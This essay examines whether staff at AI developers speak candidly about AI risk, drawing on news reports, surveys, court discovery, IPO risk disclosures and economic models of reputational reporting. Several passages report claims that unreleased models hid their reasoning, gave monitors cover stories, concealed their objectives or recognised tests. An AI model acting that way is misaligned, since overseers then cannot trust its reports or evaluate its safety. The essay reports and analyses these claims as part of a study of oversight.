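OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company took any security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. Both accounts can be true, since the employees had a channel and executives did reply. The dispute is over whether anyone acted on the concerns. A day earlier, OpenAI had itself cited security concerns raised by its researchers as the reason it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

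Eight weeks later, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful internal models. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said some models had hidden their reasoning or produced a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, others wanted to stop training new models, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

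Two dozen sources would be a very small sample for an opinion poll, although it is a lot for a news story. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up about half of one percent of its staff, and some were outside the companies. A source who says that "many" colleagues are worried is also giving an impression of other people's views, which may be skewed because worried people tend to talk to other worried people.

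The official replies were milder but did not contradict the sources. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the hardest safety work was still ahead. Neither company claimed its unreleased models were under control. The companies and the unnamed staff disagreed most about motive. The staff feared executives would put profit before safety, while Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even if it lost money by doing so.

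### What staff say under their own names

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. On the day of the resignation, he replied to Coxon that he agreed and that Anthropic had no plan yet, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also said the company was doing its best but was not on track to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. Within days, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

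Palisade Research, a nonprofit that says it broadly agrees with Coxon, has since published video interviews with twelve named people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Nanda put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more and called that absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance to a coin toss. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her salary.

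Palisade acknowledges that its sample is unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. It had recorded 22 interviews but had not published ten of them. Jeffrey Ladish, the only person from Anthropic in the published set, had already left the company.

Staff who gave their names mostly discussed AI in general, such as the chance of extinction or the pace of the industry. Those who described how a particular company tested its models, or how an unreleased model behaved, mostly stayed unnamed. Hubinger is a partial exception because he criticised his own employer's readiness, but he did not describe any particular model.

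Confidentiality agreements alone could produce this pattern, since an employee can state a probability of extinction without revealing anything confidential. Fear of retaliation may also contribute. In October 2026 a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, told the BBC that she had resigned from Google DeepMind over its military work and that her contract barred her from criticising Google for life. Colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal platform, where some posted only an emoji reading "1984", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*.

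NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that two current employees discussed the clause with the Washington Post but withheld their names because they feared action from the company. One suspected that Google could not enforce the clause, in which case its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google said it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and it removed the lifetime restriction for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged.

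Kirsch signed a confidentiality agreement with such a clause in 2024. While still employed, he wrote under his own name that AI might kill everyone, but he posted the text of the clause only after he quit. He says he had challenged it internally in September. It seems to have been easier, at least for him, to warn publicly about AI than to disclose the clause.

### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for the habit of hiding a view in public until enough other people have voiced it. Each person weighs the relief of speaking honestly against the penalty for standing out, which shrinks as more people speak. So each person has a threshold number of others who must speak before they will.

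Suppose ten engineers all privately think that a model is dangerous. One will say so regardless of what the others do, another will speak only after one colleague has, another only after two have, and so on up to nine. The first engineer speaks, which prompts the second, and eventually all ten have spoken. But if the second engineer needs two colleagues to speak first instead of one, nobody follows the first. Private opinion is the same in both cases, but an outsider would hear from ten worried engineers in the first case and only one in the second, who would seem eccentric.

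Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, described September 2026 in similar terms. He told the New York Times that people had long feared looking too alarmist, and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". The group chat fits this account, since staff said they had held these views all along. The timing fits too, since several named employees spoke up within four days of Coxon. Survey data suggest that views like Hubinger's were already common among AI researchers. In December 2024, the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the chance of extinction or permanent severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18 percent, SMARTmania reported. However, the question was broader than Hubinger's, and most respondents presumably did not work at the leading companies.

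However, some people may have sounded more frightened in September because they were more frightened. The attack on Hugging Face in July had given staff new evidence, and Coxon said that incidents like it had increased his concern.

Speaking up had also become safer before Coxon resigned. In July more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic called for a collective slowdown, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that society might need the option to buy time. An employee who warned of catastrophe in September was voicing a worry the boss had already endorsed. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman quickly agreed.

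Kuran's idea therefore explains some of what happened, but nobody can say how much. Several of the named speakers were poor examples of people who had been hiding their views. Nanda had signed the 2024 letter under his own name, and Kokotajlo had believed he was giving up a fortune to keep his right to speak. People like them have very low thresholds for speaking out, and a theory of hidden preferences is most useful for predicting the behavior of the colleagues who waited.

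Staff statements in September are still hard to explain by a simple chilling effect, in which staff sound less worried as more outsiders listen. The audience was enormous and both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning stock listings, yet current employees publicly made some of the most alarming statements on record. A narrower chilling effect on specific judgments about particular models remains plausible, because those judgments still came mostly from people who withheld their names.

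Preference falsification can also work in the other direction. Once alarm becomes the respectable view in a company, an engineer who thinks the danger is small may keep quiet. The evidence from Coxon's colleagues, the Palisade interviews and the Axios sources would not include that engineer's view.

### Surveys about speaking up

Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported that 82 percent of AI workers polled by Movchan Agency said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent fear of losing equity.

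The 82 percent figure is worth little unless we know who answered and how the agency found them, and "AI workers" could include many people who have never worked at a leading developer. The question was also so broad that someone who once failed to mention that a chatbot got a date wrong would count. The silence was in internal meetings, so the answers concern bosses and future employers more than regulators or the public.

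Staff may also keep quiet because they expect that speaking up would change nothing. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, chipmaking and research. They readily recognised ethical risks in the systems they built, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. The study was not about frontier developers, but the two OpenAI employees who emailed their executives probably faced a similar problem.

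The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for employee protections, has designed a survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Working with Coventry University, AIWI asks what concerns staff could raise, what stops them, which reporting channels they know about and how companies evaluate the concerns they receive. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer. AIWI plans to publish a report.

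The survey has to reassure nervous respondents and also keep out impostors, and these aims conflict. The team promises "no metadata collection" on the survey page, but says further down that it will check respondents by monitoring metadata on how they complete the survey. It also plans to ask trivia that only insiders would know. A careful employee who notices the contradiction about metadata might decide not to respond. The open invitation also makes it hard to calculate a meaningful response rate, because nobody knows how many eligible people saw the link. The AI Impacts survey, by contrast, had a list of people to contact, and only about a tenth of them replied. Its question about extinction received 1,489 answers.

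AIWI's interviews are less systematic but cover the relevant people, current and former AI company insiders. Many of them did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system, according to *Call on AI Companies*, part of a campaign to make developers publish their whistleblowing policies. At the time, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its policy. Even OpenAI's staff had reason to doubt its system, because reports went through the legal team that would also have to defend the company, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

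AIWI also reviewed six cases with publicly identified whistleblowers. All six whistleblowers had tried internal channels before going outside the company, and in every case the company changed something. These results may encourage potential whistleblowers more than they should, because the review leaves out employees whose warnings led to a quiet fix and those who gave up after the first unanswered email.

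None of these studies compares the same employee's private and public answers to the same question. Coxon says he has heard private and public statements contradict each other but gives no examples. The two OpenAI employees apparently told the newspaper much the same thing they had told their executives, but they never spoke publicly under their own names. AIWI's anonymous survey cannot be used to make the comparison, because nobody could match an answer to a later post or interview. A confidential survey could be, if a trusted researcher privately asked several hundred staff for a probability and compared their answers with what they later said in public.

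## Court records and securities filings

Through discovery, lawyers can compare what staff wrote privately with what their company said in public, a comparison that surveys and press reports lack. Companies know this, and some have changed how their staff write.

### How a warning becomes evidence

Two OpenAI employees emailed executives about poor monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face. If a victim of the attack sued, its lawyers would ask for those emails. The federal rules of evidence let a plaintiff use an employee's statement as proof against the employer if it concerned the employee's job, although courts normally don't accept out-of-court statements as proof of what they say. The lawyers could also use the emails to show that executives had received a warning, whether or not it was accurate.

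A company that loses a lawsuit may have to pay more if it knew about the problem. In many American states, a jury can add punitive damages if a company knew of a danger and disregarded it. In copyright cases, statutory damages are usually capped at $30,000 per work, but the cap rises to $150,000 if the infringement was willful.

Suppose a fault in a model has a 1 percent chance of leading to a lawsuit that the company loses. Damages would be $100 million if nobody had warned of the fault, and $500 million if somebody had and the company did nothing. A fix costs $2 million and removes the risk. Once a written warning exists, fixing the fault is cheaper than ignoring the warning, which costs $5 million on average. Without the warning, the average cost is only $1 million, so a company that cared only about money would prefer not to have the warning. If the fix cost $500,000, the same company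 would want the warning. Companies therefore have the most reason to discourage warnings that are expensive to act on, and postponing a major release is one of the most expensive remedies for an AI developer.

Staff may still want a written record of their warnings to protect themselves. A manager who asks for a phone call instead is only partly protected, because opposing lawyers can question everyone on the call under oath. The call still offers some protection because people forget what was said, and honest witnesses can remember it differently.

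### Greg Brockman's journal

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote about the company in a private journal. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with him, obtained the journal in his lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business, and the court unsealed excerpts in January 2026. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Brockman asked himself that question days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. The journal dominated a day of the trial in May.

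Musk's side could use the entry as evidence of what Brockman wanted while he was reassuring Musk. OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers had quoted the journal selectively. People also use journals to try out thoughts they later reject, so a question about money is weak evidence of a settled plan. Still, Brockman presumably wrote the entry without a jury in mind, so it is better evidence of his thinking than anything he wrote for Musk to read.

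Brockman reportedly stopped writing about OpenAI in the journal in 2023. If so, he may have started recording his thoughts elsewhere, or just dropped the habit. Musk's lawsuit cannot have caused the change, because he first sued in February 2024. Authors had begun suing OpenAI over copyright in 2023, and in November of that year the board dismissed Sam Altman and Brockman resigned in protest, though both returned within days. Either event could make an executive more careful about what he writes, but Brockman may also have been too busy to keep a journal.

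### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

Writers suing OpenAI wanted to know why it had deleted two datasets of books taken from Library Genesis, a website that distributes pirated copies. OpenAI first said it had deleted them because it no longer used them, and later claimed that its reasons were privileged. The writers suspected that staff had recognised a legal problem, which would help prove that the infringement was willful.

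In November 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion. She held that the company could not give a reason for the deletion and then claim that the reason was privileged when the authors asked about it, and that it had put its state of mind in dispute by claiming good faith. OpenAI said it would appeal, and a trial judge can overturn a magistrate's order, so the reasoning about good faith is not settled law.

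Wang also found that most of the messages she reviewed neither asked for legal advice nor contained any. In one group of messages, Ars Technica reported, a lawyer's only contribution was to suggest renaming the Slack channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". The new name would tell an outsider much less, but the staff kept discussing the deletion in writing, and nothing in the ruling shows that anyone changed their mind about the books.

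An earlier order by the same court, from 1 October 2025, covered messages closer to safety work. Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* describes how OpenAI tried to withhold Slack messages about "model safety and training" and about technical risks in its models. The court read the messages one by one and ordered OpenAI to produce most of them. In some, employees contemplated ignoring legal advice without saying what the advice was, so the messages revealed no privileged content. The court protected passages that repeated lawyers' advice, but it refused to treat a whole Slack channel as privileged just because the general counsel had asked for it.

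Favro, a lawyer who advises on discovery, recommends labelling privileged documents and adding a sentence that explains their legal purpose. He warns against labelling ordinary documents as privileged. If employees follow the recommendation more eagerly than the warning, engineers will write more of their safety concerns as questions to lawyers.

### Tests and chatbot conversations

A company that uses its own tests in court may have to disclose more of them than it planned. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) describes a copyright case against Anthropic in which music publishers wanted to present the results of prompting its model, Claude. The court said that a side that supplies the numerator must let the other side "discover the denominator", and it ordered the publishers to produce all their investigators' prompts and outputs, including failed attempts.

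The same logic might apply if a developer defended itself with a favorable staff survey. Plaintiffs could ask for the original answers, any follow-up messages and any unpublished surveys. A developer that expected this could keep complete records or run fewer surveys.

Staff who discuss their thoughts with a chatbot to avoid writing to a colleague also leave a record. Cox and Dabdoub describe a fraud case in which an executive used Claude to prepare documents about his situation and then sent them to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that the documents were not privileged, partly because Anthropic told users in Claude's privacy policy that their inputs were not confidential. Cox and Dabdoub, both litigators, advise companies to set up controlled tools for legal work and to assume that everything typed elsewhere is discoverable.

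### Google's deleted chats

The best record of a company changing how its staff write comes from Google's antitrust cases. In 2008, while facing legal and regulatory scrutiny, Google told employees to think twice before writing about sensitive matters and set its internal chat tool to stop saving messages by default, according to a 2024 New York Times investigation. Its later "Communicate with Care" training encouraged staff to bring lawyers into sensitive written discussions. In other training materials, which The Markup published in 2020, Google told employees to assume any document could become public and to avoid terms such as "market" and "barriers to entry".

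Google deleted employees' chats after 24 hours if the history setting was off. A company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but Google let individual employees decide which chats to save. In October 2021 Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, asked in a group chat whether history could be turned off, then tried to delete the request.

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google over its app store. Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had adopted a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to keeping chat messages and had intended to subvert discovery. He told the jury that it could assume the lost messages would have hurt Google. The jury found for Epic, but it also had other evidence, so the instruction's effect on the verdict is unknown.

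Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the government's case over Google's search business, wrote in 2024 that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid a paper trail. He thought Google had successfully trained its employees to avoid leaving one, and that this explained why the case lacked the blunt internal messages found in the earlier case against Microsoft. He imposed no sanctions because he did not need them to find Google liable. In a separate case over advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote in 2025 that Google's conduct might well deserve sanctions, but she also decided the case without them.

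The record shows that Google employees changed their wording and the channels they used. It does not show that any of them changed their beliefs about Google's market power, and after the deletions it probably never could. The judges disagreed more about how to respond than about what Google had done. If the penalty for missing records is sometimes an unfavorable jury instruction and sometimes only a reprimand, a cautious lawyer might still prefer that staff chat with the history off.

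### Unrecorded messages on Wall Street

American securities firms must keep their staff's business messages whether or not anyone has sued. In December 2021 JPMorgan's securities arm admitted that employees had routinely discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and that it had not kept those messages. The bank paid $200 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. In September 2022 the two regulators fined a group of large financial firms about $1.8 billion for similar failures, and later cases brought the total to roughly $3 billion.

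These cases establish that staff held conversations on unrecorded channels, and that the supervisors who were supposed to prevent this often took part. They provide much less evidence of why staff used those channels. A banker may have used WhatsApp because a client did, and working from home during the pandemic made personal phones more convenient. The regulators did not have to prove that anyone meant to hide anything, and without the messages it would be hard to show that staff were more candid on unrecorded channels than on recorded ones.

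AI developers have no comparable general duty to record staff conversations. If lawmakers introduced one, an engineer who discussed a model frankly on a private app would put her employer at risk of a fine, so she might have that discussion in person instead.

### Meta's research on teenagers

The allegations against Meta bear more closely on how staff report a product's dangers. In September 2025 current and former employees gave Congress documents about the company's research on young users of its virtual-reality products. They alleged that Meta had tightened its rules for sensitive research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies in 2021. According to the Washington Post, the company suggested that researchers either involve lawyers, so that privilege would protect their communications, or describe their findings more vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal".

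In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold certain communications with its lawyers. She found evidence that the lawyers had advised researchers to "block" or "button up" findings about harm to teenagers to limit the company's liability. Privilege does not protect legal advice used to further a crime or fraud. Meta answered that the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted any findings. It also said that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual-reality division on social issues, including young people's safety.

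If the allegations are true, Meta responded to exposure by changing both how its researchers worded their findings and which channels they used. Because the rules followed a specific leak, the evidence of causation would be stronger here than in most of the other cases. A large number of approved studies does not refute this, because a lawyer can approve a study and still soften its conclusions. The researchers seem to have kept their beliefs. In November 2025, Reuters reported on a court filing about an earlier Meta study, which found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. One employee worried in writing that keeping quiet about the result would resemble tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Meta said it had stopped that work because the method was flawed.

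### Why a prospectus rewards warnings

Investors can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 over an important omission from a registration statement (the filing that contains the prospectus) without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Congress later protected many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but not those made in initial public offerings. Courts give some weight to specific warnings under their own doctrine, so a company going public still benefits from including them.

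An internal warning can make it more expensive for a company to withhold information from investors. In 2018 Google's legal and policy staff predicted in a memo that disclosing a software bug that had exposed users' personal data would attract regulators. The company did not disclose the bug at the time, and in its next quarterly reports it told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a shareholder suit proceed, relying partly on the memo. Google's parent company, Alphabet, settled for $350 million in 2024. The memo would have been far less damaging if the company had told investors about the bug.

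In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful after its lawyers have told it the opposite. But the company would not have to disclose one junior attorney's doubts if six senior colleagues considered the conduct lawful. By analogy, a developer that tells investors it believes its safeguards are adequate could probably leave out a single engineer's doubts, but omitting them would be harder to defend if most of its safety team shared them.

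Under these rules, a company could benefit from publishing broad warnings while limiting specific internal ones. Broad warnings help it defend against investors' claims that they weren't told of the danger, whereas a specific memo can show that it knew more than it disclosed.

### Anthropic's warning of existential risk

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus warns that advanced AI systems could pose an existential risk without enough safeguards and oversight, especially if people misuse them or let them act with high autonomy, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* adds that the filing attributes such concerns to the company's own people as well as to outside researchers, regulators and policymakers.

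A company's warning is evidence of what its staff believe only if the company would have written something different had they believed something different. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that most of a developer's staff are seriously worried about extinction. If the company's lawyers would include a general warning 95 percent of the time when staff are worried and 90 percent of the time when they aren't, reading it should raise the reader's estimate only to about 21 percent. If a more awkward admission would appear 60 percent of the time when staff are worried and 10 percent of the time when they aren't, reading it should raise the estimate to 60 percent.

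The general warning about humanity looks closer to the first kind. It gives no probability, so an executive who puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at one in a thousand could approve it as readily as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put it at 10 to 25 percent, according to Nolan. thezvi writes that the filing mentions existential risk only in the passive voice and is written to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. Technology companies have long used risk sections to guard against shareholder suits, according to Observer's *Major Tech Companies Are Quietly Warning of A.I. Risks in SEC Filings* (2024), which reported that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet were warning investors about AI misinformation, copyright claims and harm to society.

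Yet those companies did not warn of extinction, and few if any companies ever have, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Wang and Soni compared a draft of Anthropic's prospectus with that of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Anthropic spent about 80 of 261 pages on risk, and SpaceX about 38 of 277. Both companies face the same securities law, so the law alone does not explain the difference. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, or its lawyers may be more cautious. The company also markets itself as the safety-conscious developer, and a frightening prospectus fits that reputation.

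The length of a risk section is weak evidence of danger. In word counts from *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic's risk section is the longest at 69,800 words, but Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, comes second with 50,400. Meta's earlier risk section had only 15,600.

The filing also contains admissions that are harder to explain as routine legal protection. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at concealing their objectives or behavior, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". The draft prospectus also said that models may recognize when they are being tested, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A customer deciding whether to trust the company's safety tests would want to know this. But Anthropic had already discussed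 test awareness in its system cards, so people who had read those cards would have learned less from the prospectus than investors who had not.

Anthropic also warned that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti (2026) highlights this line in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. He objects that the filing counts harms to other people only as possible costs to Anthropic, and proposes a second document about the risks to the public. This framing is expected in a prospectus, which exists to inform investors, but it presents an employee's fear for humanity as a threat to the share price.

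Speaking openly also carries political risk. The filing warns of a backlash, which Stanciuc says could include investigations or worse treatment in visa decisions for staff. An engineer who depends on a visa could see that as a reason to keep quiet. Anthropic nevertheless said it expected to keep speaking publicly about AI policy.

A sentence-by-sentence comparison of the September draft and the October filing could show whether advisers softened any warnings as the sale approached. But lawyers prepare both documents for investors, so to find out whether exposure changed what Anthropic's staff reported, a researcher would need the notes that staff sent to the people who drafted the risk section.

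### The records that reach a court

Courts see only the surviving records of companies that were sued. Musk's lawyers could read Brockman's thoughts aloud only because he had written them in a journal, which another executive with the same thoughts might not have done. Google's written record looked cleaner to Judge Mehta partly because its staff had learned to keep damaging statements out of it. Counting alarming documents could therefore make a candid company look more reckless than a secretive one.

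Court cases are also a biased sample, because plaintiffs sue companies that have money and a visible dispute, and their lawyers quote the worst sentences they find. A developer whose engineers wrote frank warnings that executives acted on may never have to show those warnings to anyone. The cases therefore probably overstate how often companies ignore or suppress what staff tell them. But they also leave out companies that suppressed it well enough to avoid a lawsuit, and court records can't be used to determine which error is larger.

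None of the AI cases above depended on an employee's judgment that a model was dangerous. Brockman's journal was about money and control, and the OpenAI copyright messages mattered for what they revealed about the use of other people's work. The Google and Wall Street cases show how staff write when they or their employers fear antitrust lawyers or find the official channel inconvenient. Engineers who fear that a model could cause a catastrophe have a stronger reason to say so in writing than a salesman has to write "market share", so it may be harder to train them not to.

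## Models of a speaker who is judged by what they report

Court records omit the warnings that people decided not to write. Economists have modelled that decision by starting from what a person privately knows and stands to gain or lose, then working out what that person would report. Their models cannot measure how often AI staff hold back, but they show when staff would have a reason to.

### One engineer and one warning

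Suppose an engineer must decide whether to warn that a new model is over a capability threshold. Before she tries it, she and everyone else put the chance that it is over at 10 percent. Using the model gives her a private signal about whether it is over, and that signal is right 80 percent of the time.

Out of 100 such models, 10 would be over the threshold. She would see a bad sign in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the 90 harmless ones. The chance that a model is over the threshold is therefore 8 in 26, or about 31 percent, after a bad sign, and 2 in 74, or 2.7 percent, after a good sign.

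Let *B* be her personal gain from a correct warning and *C* her loss from a false one, compared with saying nothing. If she puts the probability of danger at *p*, a warning is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* to her on average, so she warns when *p* is above *C*/(*B* + *C*). With *B* = 1 and *C* = 0.25, the cutoff is 20 percent. She warns after a bad sign and stays silent after a good one, so a reader can tell which she saw. Even so, 18 of her 26 warnings are false alarms. Candid warnings about a rare danger will often be wrong, and outsiders who count only the false alarms may think she is careless.

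Now suppose exposure raises *C* to 1, because a false alarm would embarrass her in front of strangers as well as colleagues. The cutoff rises to 50 percent, and she stays silent whatever she saw. A reader who knows *C* learns nothing from her silence and keeps their estimate at 10 percent. A reader who assumes she is candid wrongly lowers their estimate to 2.7 percent, and would have been better off not asking her. If readers think half the engineers are candid and the other half never warn, silence should lower their estimate to about 7 percent.

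An employer or a legislature might respond by punishing silence. If she loses 3 for saying nothing about a model that proves to be over the threshold, a correct warning leaves her 4 better off than silence would, so *B* = 4. With *C* = 1, the cutoff is again 20 percent, and she is candid. But a severe punishment could raise *B* to 40 and lower the cutoff to about 2.4 percent, which is below her belief even after a good sign. She then warns about every model, and her warnings are as uninformative as her silence was. The trusting reader now makes the opposite mistake, raising their estimate to 31 percent every time.

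Only the ratio of *B* to *C* matters. With these numbers, she is candid when *B* is between 2.25 and 36 times *C*. Exposure that raises both in proportion does not change her reports, and exposure that raises the penalty for false alarms would improve the reports of someone who had been warning about everything. The effect of exposure therefore depends on the incentives people had before, and readers of the published reports usually cannot see those incentives.

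### The wish to look able

In models of career concerns, *B* and *C* come from what other people infer about the speaker. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) describes a manager whose talent neither he nor his employers know. His output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the output, cannot write contracts that tie pay to it, and base his next wage on what they expect him to produce. He therefore works harder to seem more talented. Employers expect this extra effort, so it does not fool them, but they would underrate him if he worked less. The incentive is strongest early in a career, when employers know least about his talent.

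The economist Eugene Fama had argued that such reputations would be enough to make managers behave efficiently. Holmstrom found this true only under narrow assumptions, such as that managers do not mind risk and value future pay as much as present pay. Career motives can help or harm an employer, depending on how closely what makes a manager look good matches what makes the company money.

Exposure could make our engineer work harder on her evidence. If more testing made her sign 95 percent accurate, a bad sign would make her 68 percent sure of a problem, and she would warn even with a cutoff of 50 percent. But she can already be right about 90 percent of models by never warning. Weeks of extra testing would add only five points, which may not seem worth the trouble.

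Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, showed that an expert who only wants to appear accurate usually won't report honestly, even when the evaluator later learns the truth. In their simplest version, with two possible signs, honest reporting is possible only if the prior chance lies between one minus the sign's accuracy and the accuracy itself. For a sign that is 80 percent accurate, that range is 20 to 80 percent, and the engineer's prior of 10 percent is outside it.

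Suppose half of all engineers are able, with signs that are 90 percent accurate, and half are weak, with signs that are 70 percent accurate. An engineer doesn't know which kind she is, and neither does anyone else. An evaluator who expects honest reports will put the chance that she is able at 56 percent if she proves right and 25 percent if she proves wrong. After a bad sign, she can expect the evaluator to put that chance at 35 percent on average if she warns and 47 percent if she says the model is fine. So she says it is fine, and an evaluator who understands this ignores her report. Her cutoff for warning is 50 percent, the same as when exposure raised *C* to 1, because someone judged only on accuracy loses as much from a false warning as she gains from a correct one.

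When danger is rare, weak engineers see more bad signs than able ones do, so an engineer who sees one should also take it as evidence against her own ability.

Ottaviani and Sørensen found that when an expert's private information is more finely graded than "good" or "bad", completely honest reporting is almost never stable. In their main examples, experts lean toward what everyone already expected. Their earlier draft, *Professional Advice* (1999), concluded that an expert can credibly convey the direction of her information but not its strength. This is a problem for METR's proposal to let survey respondents write any percentage, because a finer scale does not give staff a reason to use it honestly.

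If the engineer knows she is able, and her audience expects her to state her belief rather than describe what she saw, she instead has a reason to exaggerate, because able people tend to hold more extreme beliefs. The model has some laboratory support. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that reports were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain.

### Speaking after a colleague

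Suppose the candid engineer with a cutoff of 20 percent is in a meeting where a colleague has just said the model looked fine to him. Everyone's estimate of the chance that the model is over the threshold drops to 2.7 percent. If she saw a bad sign, it cancels out his good one and her estimate returns to 10 percent, which is below her cutoff, so she says nothing. She would also have said nothing after a good sign, so the next person learns nothing from her silence and faces the same choice. In a meeting of sixteen, one reassuring remark could silence the other fifteen, even though about twelve of them would have seen bad signs if the model was over the threshold.

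Economists call this statistical herding, and it can happen without any fear of exposure. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) added concern for reputation. In its model, managers protect their careers by copying one another's investments and ignoring their own information. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) describes the motive as sharing the blame, since a manager who is wrong along with others looks better than one who is wrong alone. The model assumes that able managers see parts of the same truth, so their judgments tend to agree, while weak managers see unrelated noise. Disagreeing with a colleague therefore suggests that at least one of the two is weak.

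*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000), a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, showed that the assumption is mostly unnecessary. Without it, herding disappears in the symmetric version of the model only if both outcomes were equally likely to begin with. Reputational herding should therefore be more common than Scharfstein and Stein claimed. Engineers at one company may also meet the assumption, since they test the same model with the same tools, and an engineer who misses a flaw has an excuse if everyone else missed it too.

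A company can avoid much of this by collecting written answers before staff hear one another's, which is an advantage of a survey over a meeting. The advantage shrinks if someone then goes back and tells the dissenters what most people said.

### The fear of looking biased

An engineer may hold back her real view even if she cares only about good decisions. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants. The decision maker thinks she may be biased, in which case she would recommend the same thing whatever she knew. In the paper's example, a social scientist who is not racist concludes that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. She recommends it anyway, because opposing it would make her look racist and reduce her influence over later decisions.

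Suppose executives think that 80 percent of their engineers are honest and 20 percent are alarmists who warn about every model. If honest engineers report what they see, anyone who stays silent must be honest. When an engineer gives a false warning, the executives' estimate of the chance that she is honest falls from 80 to 44 percent. It also falls, to 76 percent, when her warning proves correct, because an alarmist would have been right about that model too. So *B* is negative for her reputation.

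An honest adviser will still warn if the decision about this model matters enough to her. Morris shows that if later decisions matter much more, her advice conveys no information. Honest advisers avoid the message that makes them look biased, which makes it more suspicious, until even biased advisers gain nothing by sending it. Judging advisers can also help, because biased ones may moderate their advice to protect their reputations, and the decision maker may learn which advisers are biased. Any of these effects can outweigh the others, so Morris does not conclude that decision makers should stop judging their advisers.

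Outside the company, people often suspect staff of the opposite bias, as Mary Phuong invited her viewers to do. If an audience thinks that 20 percent of staff are loyalists who call every model safe, then by the same arithmetic an honest engineer who saw a good sign has a reason to warn anyway, because reassurance could make her look like a loyalist. The same person might therefore understate a danger to her manager and overstate it to a journalist.

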